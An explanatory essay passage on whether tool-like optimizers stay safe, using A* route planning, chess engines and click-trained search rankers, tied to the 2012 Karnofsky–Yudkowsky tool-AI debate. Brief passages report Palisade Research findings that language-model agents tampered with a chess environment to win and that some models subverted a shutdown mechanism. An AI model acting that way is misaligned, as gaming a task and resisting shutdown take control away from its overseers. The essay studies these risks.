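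## Route planners: choosing within a fixed map

Both sides of the 2012 exchange used the route planner in their arguments, and its search is simple enough to follow by hand. The planner stores the road network as a graph, in which points represent junctions and the links between them represent stretches of road. Each link has a number, such as the minutes it takes to drive. The candidates for each request are all the paths from the start to the destination. A city has far too many paths to list, so the planner needs a method that finds a good one without checking most of the others.

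### A* search on a small map

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for this. For every junction $n$ that it reaches, it stores $g(n)$, the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$. It also uses $h(n)$, an estimate of the cost still to go, such as the straight-line distance to the destination divided by the highest legal speed. The sum

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

estimates the cost of the best full route through $n$. The algorithm then runs as follows.

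1. Put the start on a list of open junctions, with $g = 0$.
2. Take the junction with the lowest $f$ off the list.
3. If it is the destination, stop and return the path that led there.
4. Otherwise, work out what it costs to reach each neighboring junction through this one. If that beats the neighbor's stored cost, or the neighbor has none, store the new cost and path and put the neighbor on the list.
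5. Go back to step 2.

In this example, a map has a start S, a destination G and two junctions, A and B. Travel takes 2 minutes on S–A, 4 on S–B, 1 on A–B, 7 on A–G and 3 on B–G. The estimated times to G are 5 minutes from S, 4 from A, 3 from B and 0 from G itself.

| Junction taken | Its $f$ | What the algorithm stores |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 + 5 = 5 | A at 2 + 4 = 6; B at 4 + 3 = 7 |
| A | 6 | B through A at 3 + 3 = 6, replacing 7; G through A at 9 + 0 = 9 |
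| B | 6 | G through B at 6 + 0 = 6, replacing 9 |
| G | 6 | Nothing; it returns S–A–B–G |

The route takes 6 minutes. The other routes that visit no junction twice take 7, 9 and 12 minutes. A* always finds the fastest route if the estimates never exceed the true times. As long as a faster route exists, some junction on it is still on the list with an $f$ no higher than that route's time, so the algorithm takes that junction before G.

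### How the search method changes the answer

On a large network even A* can be slow. Weighted A* multiplies the estimate by a number $w$ greater than 1, which makes the search favour junctions that look close to the destination. With $w = 3$, the first step gives A a value of 2 + 12 = 14 and B a value of 4 + 9 = 13, so the algorithm takes B first. The route through B gives G a value of 7, which is lower than A's 14, so the algorithm takes G next and returns S–B–G.

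The weighted search examined one junction fewer and returned a route one minute longer. It can never return a route that takes more than $w$ times as long as the fastest, which here sets a limit of 18 minutes. On this map, any weight between 1 and 2 still gives the 6-minute route, and any weight above 2 gives the 7-minute one. In Yudkowsky's measure, with the four routes equally likely beforehand, plain A* exerts 2 bits of optimization power and the weighted version 1 bit.

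Both programs used driving time as the criterion and could compute the exact time of any route they examined. They gave different answers only because they searched differently. Yudkowsky used weighted A* to make this point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, and his Rubik's Cube example can be described the same way. The cube's positions also form a graph, in which every move is a link of length 1. These lengths are exact, but nobody has a perfect $h$, because nobody can tell by looking how many moves apart two positions are. Decades of mathematics went into the search, since the criterion (fewer moves) was never in doubt.

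Checking a planner's criterion therefore covers only part of what determines its output. This hardly matters for a route planner, because we can prove a bound such as the factor of 3 and every candidate is just a way of driving to G. It would matter more if some high-scoring candidates were harmful and the search reached those first.

### What limits a route planner

Four features of this program keep its selection harmless, apart from ordinary mistakes.

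A route planner chooses among paths on a graph that someone else made. In the 2012 discussions, one commenter imagined telling a superintelligent car to get to Albany as fast as possible, and the car sending other drivers manipulative emails to keep them at home. The emails would shorten the trip, but A* could not return a plan that includes them, whatever the weights, because it only returns paths on the graph.

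The data stay fixed while the program runs. A* reads the link costs and never changes them or goes looking for new ones.

A route planner's score adds up the weights of the links in a path and has no term for what the driver believes, prefers or does next. As another commenter put it, "Google Maps does not manipulate you, because it does not see you." A planner that scored its messages by the driver's reaction would lack this protection against manipulation.

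Finally, nothing carries over to the next request. If the driver discards the route, the next search starts from the same map and estimates, and the program has no record of a failure to make up for.

A reader of Yudkowsky's reply used these limits to define tool AI. He suggested that it covers the cases in which people can represent the relevant part of the world as a network, mark a start and an end, and run an optimization algorithm. The network may be out of date and the algorithm clumsy, but he thought the disasters that worry safety researchers need a wider scope, and that people could do dry runs until they trusted the model. He conceded that reducing the world to a network is really hard, so his definition leaves out most problems for which anyone would want a superhuman adviser.

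### Which limits survive in a general planner

Karnofsky was proposing an artificial general intelligence, so the four features have to be checked again for a planner that takes any question.

Programmers could keep the data fixed during a run, as Karnofsky did in his 2011 program. The answers then become outdated, and one commenter doubted that a fixed dataset would be enough for a system meant to answer everything unless the dataset were enormous. Programmers could also erase the program's memory between requests, which would preserve the fourth feature inside the machine.

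The map is harder to keep fixed when people act on the planner's advice. The reader who proposed the network definition imagined a planner that advises schoolchildren on subjects and careers. Advising one child seems safe. But if every child uses it and it recommends medicine to too many of them, a medical career loses value, and the planner has to decide which children to steer elsewhere. If an economic model then takes in all the advice and its forecasts become the planner's next dataset, earlier answers have shaped the data for later ones, even though the program itself has no memory.

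A general planner cannot choose from a fixed set of candidates, because nobody can draw a graph of every possible answer to "how should this company grow?" It has to construct its own options, which may include the Albany emails or something like them. In tool mode the program would only print such a plan. But another commenter pointed out that most of the benefit of a very capable adviser would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them, and a person could unknowingly carry out a harmful step in such a plan.

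Driving time depends on roads, but the success of a plan to reorganize a hospital depends on how nurses, patients and managers respond to it. Predicting that success requires a model of people, and plans score higher when they influence those people in useful ways. This follows from the question being asked, even if the program has no goal of its own.

One commenter proposed building many narrow programs, each with its own limited map, with people between them. This would keep all four features. Others replied that narrow programs already exist and that Karnofsky was proposing something more general. The route planner shows that bounded selection is safe, but much of its safety comes from limits that a general planner would have to give up.

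### Criteria learned from drivers

Real planners already differ somewhat from the small-map example, starting with how they score routes. Most drivers care about tolls, hills, road surfaces and awkward turns as well as speed. Engineers can write penalties for these by hand, or they can use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the penalties that would explain the routes people choose.

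*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied inverse reinforcement learning to a road graph with about 200 million states, using 110 million trips as training data. The program starts with a provisional score for every link and works out which routes people would drive if they followed those scores. It compares these with the routes people actually drove, raises the scores of links that drivers used more than expected, lowers the scores of links they used less, and repeats.

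Suppose drivers on the small map keep taking S–B–G because A–B is a rough track. Training would raise the time the planner assigns to A–B, and once that passed 2 minutes, plain A* would also return S–B–G. The weighted search returned the same route earlier because of a shortcut in the search, so a user who sees only the display cannot tell whether the criterion or the shortcut produced it.

*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) reports how often the top route exactly matched the one a driver took. For car trips worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9 percent of the time, the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties 42.8 percent, and the learned score 49.6 percent. The relative gain over the hand-tuned version was 15.9 percent for cars and 24.1 percent for two-wheelers such as mopeds. In the paper's example from Nottingham, the old system treated a road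 as private because of a large gate and sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, drivers kept using the road, and the learned score corrected the mistake.

Learning the criterion changes little about the selection. Google computes the scores for the whole graph in advance, and each request triggers an ordinary graph search over those stored, fixed numbers, so the first three features hold as before. The fourth is weaker because the trips came from people using the app's navigation, and presumably many of them were following a route that an earlier version had suggested. Their choices are therefore partly the planner's own past output. The paper also accepts that flawed routes in the data will teach the program some preferences that its users do not have.

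A learned criterion is also harder to inspect. An engineer can read a list of penalties for U-turns and unpaved roads, whereas the largest learned model has 360 million parameters. But most of these are adjustments to single links, so a person can still look up a suspicious road and investigate why its score changed, which is how the Nottingham gate was found.

### Traffic effects without an aim

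Planners also affect the world through the number of people who follow them. Suppose 100 drivers want to go from S to G on the small map, and the track from A to B takes 1 minute when empty, plus another minute for every 50 cars on it. S–A–B–G takes 6 minutes for a lone driver, so the planner recommends it to all 100. If they all follow the advice, the track takes 3 minutes and the route takes 8. They would all have arrived sooner on S–B–G, which still takes 7. Each search was correct for the data it used, and the advice was bad only because so many people received it at once.

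Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, looked for this effect in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They took routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom and raised the share of drivers who followed them from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The other drivers took the fastest route with some random error, to imitate people who know a city imperfectly. At full adoption in heavy traffic, the number of road segments in use fell by 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 4 to 7 percent in Milan and 10 to 14 percent in Rome.

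The services usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but the effect of full adoption varied. In Rome, full adoption of Bing Maps left emissions 9.1 percent higher than no adoption, while in Milan, full adoption of Google Maps or the TomTom services cut them by 19 to 22 percent. TomTom's eco-routing, whose criterion includes fuel, followed the same pattern. Cornacchia and colleagues also tested a plain square grid. With one stream of traffic, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, and the benefit leveled off only when two streams crossed in the middle. The harm therefore seems to come from interaction between drivers, which is not part of any single route request.

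These simulations use typical traffic for the time of day, so they leave out live rerouting around jams. Tomkins and Tsogsuren, of Google Research, simulated real-time navigation in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps users save 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their emissions. Google was evaluating its own product, using light pandemic traffic. Both results can be right, because Cornacchia and colleagues also found benefits at low adoption and in light traffic.

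In their simulations, traffic moved mainly onto highways and other large roads. Complaints in newspapers tend to be about traffic moving the other way. In 2017, apps repeatedly sent drivers off jammed highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) attributes such cases to the combined effect of many individual shortest-path answers and lists the harms, including noise, worn roads, danger near schools and blocked access to hospitals.

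None of this is agent-like risk. A* would return the same route whether the track from A to B was empty or full of users, as long as its stored costs did not change, and nothing in it favors a jam in Leonia over a quiet street. The size of the effect also depends little on how strongly each search selects. Picking the best of three routes is weak selection, but doing so for most drivers in a city can change its traffic patterns.

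### Routing that takes traffic into account

Newer planners include these effects in the score. In the example with 100 drivers, the total driving time is lowest when 25 of them take the track. Those 25 need 6.5 minutes and the other 75 need 7. But each of the 75 could save almost half a minute by switching, so a planner that serves each driver separately will keep sending people down the track until both routes take 7 minutes. An engineer can prevent this by adding half a minute to the planner's travel time for A–B. The two routes then score the same when exactly 25 cars are on the track.

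*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a similar experiment that Google ran on real roads in ten American cities for six months. On alternating days, engineers penalized about 100 congested road segments in each city so that Google Maps preferred other routes with similar travel times. Fewer than 2 percent of trips received a different recommendation. Speeds rose by around 2 percent on the penalized segments and by about 0.35 percent on all affected roads, including those that took the diverted cars. The savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year are a projection, as iCulture's *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* points out.

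According to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), the altered routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones, and Google did not disclose whether it had told the cities beforehand. The California legislature has since passed a bill that would order a study of how navigation apps affect roads. In September 2026 the bill was awaiting the governor's decision.

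In this experiment, the search still found the lowest-cost path on a graph with fixed costs. The engineers wanted to relieve congestion and built that aim into the costs, so the case is closer to an operator using a tool for the operator's purposes than to a tool developing purposes of its own. But it exposes a gap in Karnofsky's picture, in which the person reading the output is the check on it. A driver can reject a route but can't see the traffic pattern that all the routes produce together, or the added costs behind the recommendation.

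The engineers chose the segments in advance, based on past congestion. If a program instead monitored the roads and raised the surcharge whenever a jam came back, traffic would tend to return to a target after a disturbance. The drivers, the roads and the planner would then together form an optimizing system in Flint's sense, even though each output would still be a suggested route on a screen.

Research prototypes are moving in this direction. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) uses language models to coordinate the routes of many vehicles. On the New York road network, it spread traffic more evenly than Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with every estimate set to zero. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated the village of Schattdorf and found that rerouting 5 percent of vehicles every six minutes lowered nitrogen dioxide around homes,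 while rerouting more brought no further reduction. That result comes from a single run in a village with several parallel streets.

Route planning gets harder when the data isn't fixed. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) avoids this difficulty by treating travel times and pollution as given, though it acknowledges that large-scale adoption would change both. *Routing Around the Queue* (2026) lets vehicles share congestion reports as they drive and decide whether to take a bypass that is 6 percent longer. Its congestion-aware routing cut carbon dioxide across the whole fleet by 3.28 percent, with no detectable gain in light traffic. In an early version, vehicles kept switching between the two roads as new reports arrived, so the designers had to lock each diversion once a vehicle had chosen it. Even then, in one variant, 29 of the 63 vehicles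 sent to the bypass ended up rerouted, and that group's average emissions rose. According to the paper, the most likely cause is that a vehicle receives reports about the first stretch of the direct road before reports about the jam further along, so the direct road briefly looks better.

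## Chess engines: scoring moves by what follows

A route planner using A* adds up stored costs without calculating how drivers respond to its advice by filling up the recommended road. A chess engine can't ignore how others respond, because the value of a move depends on what the opponent plays next. It therefore uses look-ahead, which means scoring an option by working out what would happen after it, including others' responses. Look-ahead requires a world model, the part of a system that predicts what would follow from an option. A chess engine's world model is the rules of chess.

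### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose White can choose between two moves, and higher scores are better for White. Move 1 allows Black two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5. Black will pick the reply worth 3, so Move 1 is worth 3. This rule is called minimax, because it takes the maximum when White is to move and the minimum when Black is:

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a v(s_a) & \text{if White moves in position } s \\ \min_a v(s_a) & \text{if Black moves in position } s \end{cases}$$

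Here $s_a$ is the position after move $a$.

Move 2 also allows two replies, and the first leads to a position worth 2. Black could choose that reply, so Move 2 is worth at most 2, whatever the second reply leads to. Move 1 already guarantees 3, so the program can skip the second reply. Skipping replies in this way is called alpha-beta pruning.

In this tree, the program scores three final positions instead of four. If it had started with Move 2, it would have needed all four, because it would have had no guaranteed 3 to compare with. The order of the moves affects how many positions the program scores but never the value of the best move, whereas the shortcut in weighted A* could change the route.

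The savings grow quickly with depth. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means $30^4$, or 810,000, final positions. With the best possible ordering, alpha-beta needs to score only 1,799 of them. Real engines also cut short many lines that merely look unpromising. These cuts can miss a good move, so the search method does affect an engine's answer.

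### The evaluation function and the search

Few searches reach the end of the game. An engine usually stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead. A crude version counts material, with 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen. If material is even and White's queen takes a defended pawn, the count is +1 for White right after the capture and −8 after Black takes the queen. The same function gives a much more accurate score when the search applies it after Black's reply.

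Stockfish, a free engine that usually tops computer rankings, combines an evaluation that gives values to positions with an alpha-beta search that uses those values to find the best move, according to the release notes for Stockfish 12. That version added a small neural network to the evaluation, alongside an older formula that programmers had written by hand from chess concepts. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the formula and added a second network for quick evaluations. Stockfish 15.1 had already changed the meaning of a +1 score from an advantage of one pawn to a value tied to the likelihood of winning.

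According to the notes for Stockfish 18, the engine can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. It also corrects its evaluations during a search, based on patterns it has found so far. This differs slightly from the route planner, whose stored costs never change during a run, but the corrections only affect the program's estimates of chess positions.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, combines evaluation and search differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes Leela's neural network, which has one output that suggests which moves to explore and another that predicts the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search then visits possible future positions many times, favoring moves with a strong suggestion or a good predicted result. Leela plays the move with the most visits.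 Its final criterion is therefore a count that the search produces, and nobody could check it separately the way an engineer can check the driving times in a road graph.

Search makes the same network much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives one network an Elo rating of 1,658 when it picks moves directly and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A 400-point lead in Elo means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every point the weaker one gets. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 Elo points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a public ranking list had Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 in April 2026.

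### Analysis mode and play mode

A chess program can analyze a position that a user enters, listing the best moves with their scores, or play its best move against an opponent. The same Stockfish download does both, and its developers promise "stronger play and more accurate analysis" in the release notes. The engine sends its chosen move as text to a separate graphical interface, which either displays the move or plays it.

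The calculation is the same in both modes, except that a longer list takes some extra work. Alpha-beta shows that Move 2 is worth at most 2 but doesn't find its exact value. To get a proper score for the second-best move, the engine has to search again with the best move excluded. Karnofsky's tool mode would need this extra search because it also reports other high-scoring actions, but the search adds no new kind of option or aim.

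Any difference in risk must therefore come from what happens to the move after the calculation. If a player copies the engine's top suggestion onto the board at every turn, the game goes exactly as it would have in play mode with the same searches. The player makes a difference only by rejecting a suggestion, and most rejections will make the play worse because Stockfish is stronger than any human, even on old hardware. A person can still contribute knowledge from outside chess. For example, a teacher may pick the third-best move to give a child a chance to find a nice reply, which the engine's score doesn't take into account.

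Demski distinguishes selection from control, and *Selection vs Control* describes a chess program as a control process implemented with a selection process. He considers this the best way known to build very powerful controllers. He finds such a controller clearly agent-like, though he suspects that systems become agent-like somewhat before they reach this point.

He also points out that a good search contains control of its own. Each position the engine examines uses time it can't get back, so it has to steer its effort towards promising lines as it goes, as Leela does when it distributes its visits. This inner control is directed only at finding a good move quickly, and it runs in both modes. Analysis mode removes only the outer layer, in which the engine's own moves produce the next position it has to deal with, and a player who copies every suggestion restores that layer.

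### Why an engine never bribes its opponent

Minimax models a hostile opponent, since in every line Black plays the move that is worst for White. Yet no chess engine tries to bribe or distract its human opponent, although either could help it win.

One reason is that the candidate set contains only legal moves. Leela's network produces a number for every pair of squares that a piece might move between. The program then sets the numbers for all illegal moves to minus infinity, which gives them zero probability, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The program therefore cannot choose an illegal move, whatever the network has learned.

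The other reason is that the world model represents the pieces, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights, but not the opponent's finances or attention. If a programmer added "offer the opponent $100" to the list of moves, the model could not predict that the offer improves White's position, so the search would have no basis for choosing it.

Minimax doesn't set traps, because it assumes the opponent never makes a mistake. A different model of the opponent would change this. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a family of networks called Maia-3 to predict which move a person will play, given both players' ratings. The largest one predicted 57.1 percent of moves correctly in a set of online games. The paper mentions human-like play and teaching as uses, but a programmer could also replace minimax's perfect opponent with these predictions.

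Suppose Black's second reply to Move 2 is worth 12 to White, and the model predicts that a player of Black's strength finds the correct reply, worth 2, only 30 percent of the time. Move 2 is then worth $0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 12 = 9$ on average, while Move 1 is worth no more than 5. The engine would choose Move 2, even though it is worse against good play, because this opponent will probably choose the wrong reply. With a model of a fallible person, the same search selects moves that exploit human weakness. It still chooses only among legal chess moves, since the candidate set has not changed.

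In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that language-model agents told to win at chess sometimes tampered with the game's environment. Like chess engines, these agents aimed to win, but they could do more than make legal moves.

### Strong chess without search

Two lines of research have tested whether strong chess requires explicit search. In the first, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a neural network with 270 million parameters at Google DeepMind. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The resulting 15 billion or so estimates would have taken a single Stockfish process about 24 years. The network learned to predict these estimates. To play, it predicts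 the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program chooses the move with the highest prediction.

The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4 percent of a set of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization cannot explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33 percent of the positions had appeared in its training data. But Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, warn against calling such networks grandmasters. The same network was rated only 2,299 in a tournament against other programs, online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in long games.

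The program plays "without search" in the sense that it doesn't build a tree of future positions. It still compares about 30 candidate moves by a score and returns the best, so it performs selection in the full sense. It also learned from the results of search, since Stockfish searched ahead to produce the program's training data.

Monroe and colleagues have since trained a 191-million-parameter network for Leela, also by imitating a search. The table combines their ratings with those of Ruoss and colleagues. The last row comes from a separate tournament in which Monroe and colleagues fixed the DeepMind network's rating at 2,299, so the comparison is approximate.

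| Program | Picks a move directly | Scores the result of each legal move | With 400 rounds of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, early 2024 | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| DeepMind network | Not listed | 2,299 | Not listed |
| Leela with the new network | 2,374 | 2,466 | Not listed |

When the new network picks a move directly, it uses less than 2 percent of the DeepMind network's computation per move and still gets a higher rating. Search is still valuable, though. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 rating points and won three online tournaments that included Stockfish.

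A program can also choose moves that are each excellent on their own and still let a winning game end in a draw, because a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The DeepMind network receives only the current position, with almost no history, so Ruoss and colleagues needed a workaround to keep it from drifting into such draws.

Miłosz and colleagues measured a similar gap. They continued training the strongest released network of this type through self-play, and its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. They trained another copy only on puzzles, and it made the largest gains in tactics of any version they tried but lost about 260 rating points in games. A puzzle tests one selection in a position chosen because it has a single winning line, whereas a game tests a long series of selections in positions that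 the earlier ones helped to create.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network without an external search might still have learned to look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues examined Leela's move-picking network, which has 109 million parameters and 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then delivers checkmate on h4. They wanted to know whether the network represents the rook move while choosing the knight move.

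To test this, they changed a detail of the position, such as the place of one piece, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the resulting internal values for a single square into a run on the original board. In the tenth layer, copying the values for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 percent. Copying the values for most other squares had much less effect. They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one of its values to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that kind in the network, seriously hurt the network's performance on more than 10 percent of the puzzles.

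Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read White's second move from the network's internal values. It identified the square where that move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a classifier trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only along one line of play, in hard puzzles that the network had solved. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak.

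Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that a newer Leela network processes different candidate moves along largely parallel pathways. That fits Cruz's result. But in one position where a queen move gives checkmate, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to one pawn's defensive role.

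Sandmann and colleagues showed that this is a pattern. They worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer, and in many puzzles a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was working in these cases, and in 97 percent of them the network's own prediction of the result favored the correct move over the one it chose. The late layers had shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from concepts such as king safety, it recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions.

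Leela's network probably compares lines of play to some extent, but it does not simply output the line that wins the comparison, so it only partly fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Stockfish plainly satisfies it. The two programs will often recommend the same move, and they differ more in how far people can check them. Stockfish can display the line behind its score, and a user can play it through. Lin and colleagues had to build special tools to explain one bad choice by Leela's network.

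### Does a chess engine want to win?

Karnofsky considered it a category error to say that a program in tool mode wants anything, and he counted the chess engine Rybka as a tool. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, explains that an AI wants something in their sense if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings or human-style desires.

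An engine in play mode satisfies this definition on the board. It anticipates the opponent's replies and finds another plan when one fails. Describing it this way also helps predict the result of a game. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, points out that anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves. They only need to know what the engine steers towards and that it is much stronger than they are. The same prediction holds for any sufficiently strong program, whether or not it searches ahead.

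The calculation doesn't favor either player. Minimax works out the best play for both sides, so an engine in analysis mode will recommend a strong move for White and then an equally strong reply for Black. Its calculations steer a game toward a White win only when a person or an interface gives it the white pieces and plays its moves. So Karnofsky is right about the program that calculates. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition applies to the larger system of the engine and whatever plays its moves for one side, and calling that use a category error would miss what they mean by the word.

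One test of the word is what else it would lead someone to expect. A person who badly wants to win might refuse to leave the board a move before checkmate. An essay quoted in a reader comment on the Human Progress newsletter says that no chess engine resists being switched off at that point, and that today's language models are equally indifferent. The commenter disputes the claim about language models, citing a different Palisade study in which some models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. That study doesn't contradict the observation about chess engines. Stockfish's search includes only chess moves, so the power switch never appears in it.

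Superhuman skill at chess has produced wanting, in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, only within the game. This is weak evidence against a broad reading of their claim. *The Road to Wanting*, also on the book's website, argues that evolution kept building animals that behave as though they want things because general strategies worked against a wider range of obstacles. Stockfish faces only one kind of obstacle, an opponent's legal reply, so we can learn little from its record about a system that has to overcome many kinds.

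## Search engines: ranking that learns from people's responses

A chess engine's score depends on the opponent's replies, which the engine can work out from the rules of the game. A search engine has no such rules for working out how people will respond to a list of web pages, so it has to learn from what people did with earlier lists. Its own past output therefore becomes part of the evidence for its next scores.

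### From a query to a new scoring rule

When somebody types a query, the process runs through five stages.

1. The engine looks up the words in an index that it built in advance and retrieves perhaps a thousand candidate pages out of billions.
2. It scores each candidate on features such as how closely the text matches the query and how many other sites link to the page.
3. It sorts the candidates by score and displays the top ten or so.
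4. It records what the user does, including which results they click and how soon they come back to the list.
5. Engineers use these records to update the scoring rule, and later users get lists from the new version.

The first three stages select outputs in the same way a route planner does. The last two remove one of the route planner's safeguards, because information now carries over from one request to the next.

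The update often relies on learning to rank, in which a program adjusts the scoring rule until it fits examples of pages in the right order. A common method compares pages two at a time. If page $i$ has score $s_i$ and page $j$ has score $s_j$, the probability that $i$ should stand above $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ above } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50 percent probability that page $i$ belongs above page $j$, and a score 1 point higher for page $i$ gives 73 percent. If an example then shows $j$ above $i$, the program lowers $s_i$ and raises $s_j$ by amounts proportional to 0.73. If the example shows $i$ above $j$, the program raises $s_i$ and lowers $s_j$ by amounts proportional to 0.27. Examples that the program rated less likely therefore change the scores more.

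Engineers can get the examples for this formula by paying people to judge pages or by using clicks, which are cheap and plentiful but misleading in their raw form.

### Position bias

Suppose page X is relevant to 30 percent of the people who enter a query, and page Y is relevant to 40 percent. X is ranked first, where 90 percent of users look at it, and Y is ranked lower, where 50 percent do. If people click on a result whenever they look at it and find it relevant, 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent click on X and 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent click on Y. A program that ranks pages by raw clicks will keep X on top, although Y is relevant to more people.

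More data of the same kind won't help, because either order produces clicks that seem to confirm it. If Y had started on top, 36 percent of users would have clicked it and 15 percent would have clicked X.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) presents what has become the standard correction, which divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position. Out of 1,000 users, 270 click X and 200 click Y. The probability of looking is 0.9 for X's position and 0.5 for Y's, so the corrected counts are 270 / 0.9 = 300 and 200 / 0.5 = 400. These match the true relevance of 30 and 40 percent, so Y moves up.

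The engine can estimate those probabilities with a small experiment. If it shows Y in first place to a few users, Y's click rate rises from 20 to 36 percent. Y is as relevant as before, so the lower position must get 20/36 of the attention that the top gets, and the engine needs only this ratio. Counting each click in the lower position as 36/20, or 1.8, clicks gives Y 360 clicks to X's 270, which is again 4 to 3.

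An older approach treats a click on a page as a sign that the user preferred it to every skipped page above it. These preferences always contradict the current order, so a ranker trained on them tends to reverse the list. The correction by Joachims and colleagues avoids this problem and improved the results of a working search engine in their tests. But it cannot help a page ranked so low that nobody looks at it, because dividing zero clicks by any number still gives zero.

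It also assumes that a page's relevance is fixed and that the page's position obscures it. If reading Y changes what people want to read next, the clicks come from people whose interests the ranking has helped to shape.

### Three criteria for the same list

A ranker can pursue at least three different criteria, and they differ in whether a change in the users can raise the score.

Paid raters can judge how relevant each page is to a query. They work from the page and the query, so their scores don't reflect what happens to users afterwards. Their judgments are also flawed because they usually see only the most promising pages, and engineers count the rest as irrelevant. Raters also have to guess what people meant by the query.

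A ranker can instead predict what users will do with the list they see. Social media companies do much the same with their feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, such as replying to it or staying on it for at least two minutes.

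Another possible criterion is users' behavior over weeks, such as how often they return. Suppose two articles answer the same health question. One is plain, and the other is alarming and leaves its readers worried enough to keep searching.

| Criterion | Plain article | Alarming article | Which goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' judgment, out of 5 | 4 | 2 | Plain |
| Predicted clicks on this list | 30% | 28% | Plain |
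| Searches per user over the next four weeks | 10 | 14 | Alarming |

If no article could affect users, the first two rows would stay the same, since they depend only on the page and the user's state at that moment. In the third row, the alarming article would lose its advantage, because all of it came from changing people. So only the third criterion rewards changing users. The other two may rank the alarming article first for some other query, but not because of its later effect on the reader.

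Rewarding change isn't always bad, since a page that teaches somebody to cook may also bring that person back. Milli and colleagues mention a proposed method that uses return visits as a sign that recommendations served people's considered preferences rather than their impulses. However, a criterion based on return visits counts a worried reader who comes back the same as a satisfied one.

Real platforms mix the criteria. Companies often compare two versions of a ranker in an A/B test, which gives each version to a random group of users, and look for the version that keeps more people on the platform. The ranker may then order each list by predicted engagement, while the company chooses which ranker to keep by a longer-term measure.

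### Retraining on an audience that the ranker has changed

A ranker that only predicts clicks can produce the same result by accident. In the example, the plain article starts on top, and some users read the alarming one further down. They become more interested in the topic, and the alarming article's click rate rises from 28 to 35 percent. The next version of the ranker is trained on these clicks and puts the alarming article first, so more people read it and become interested in the topic.

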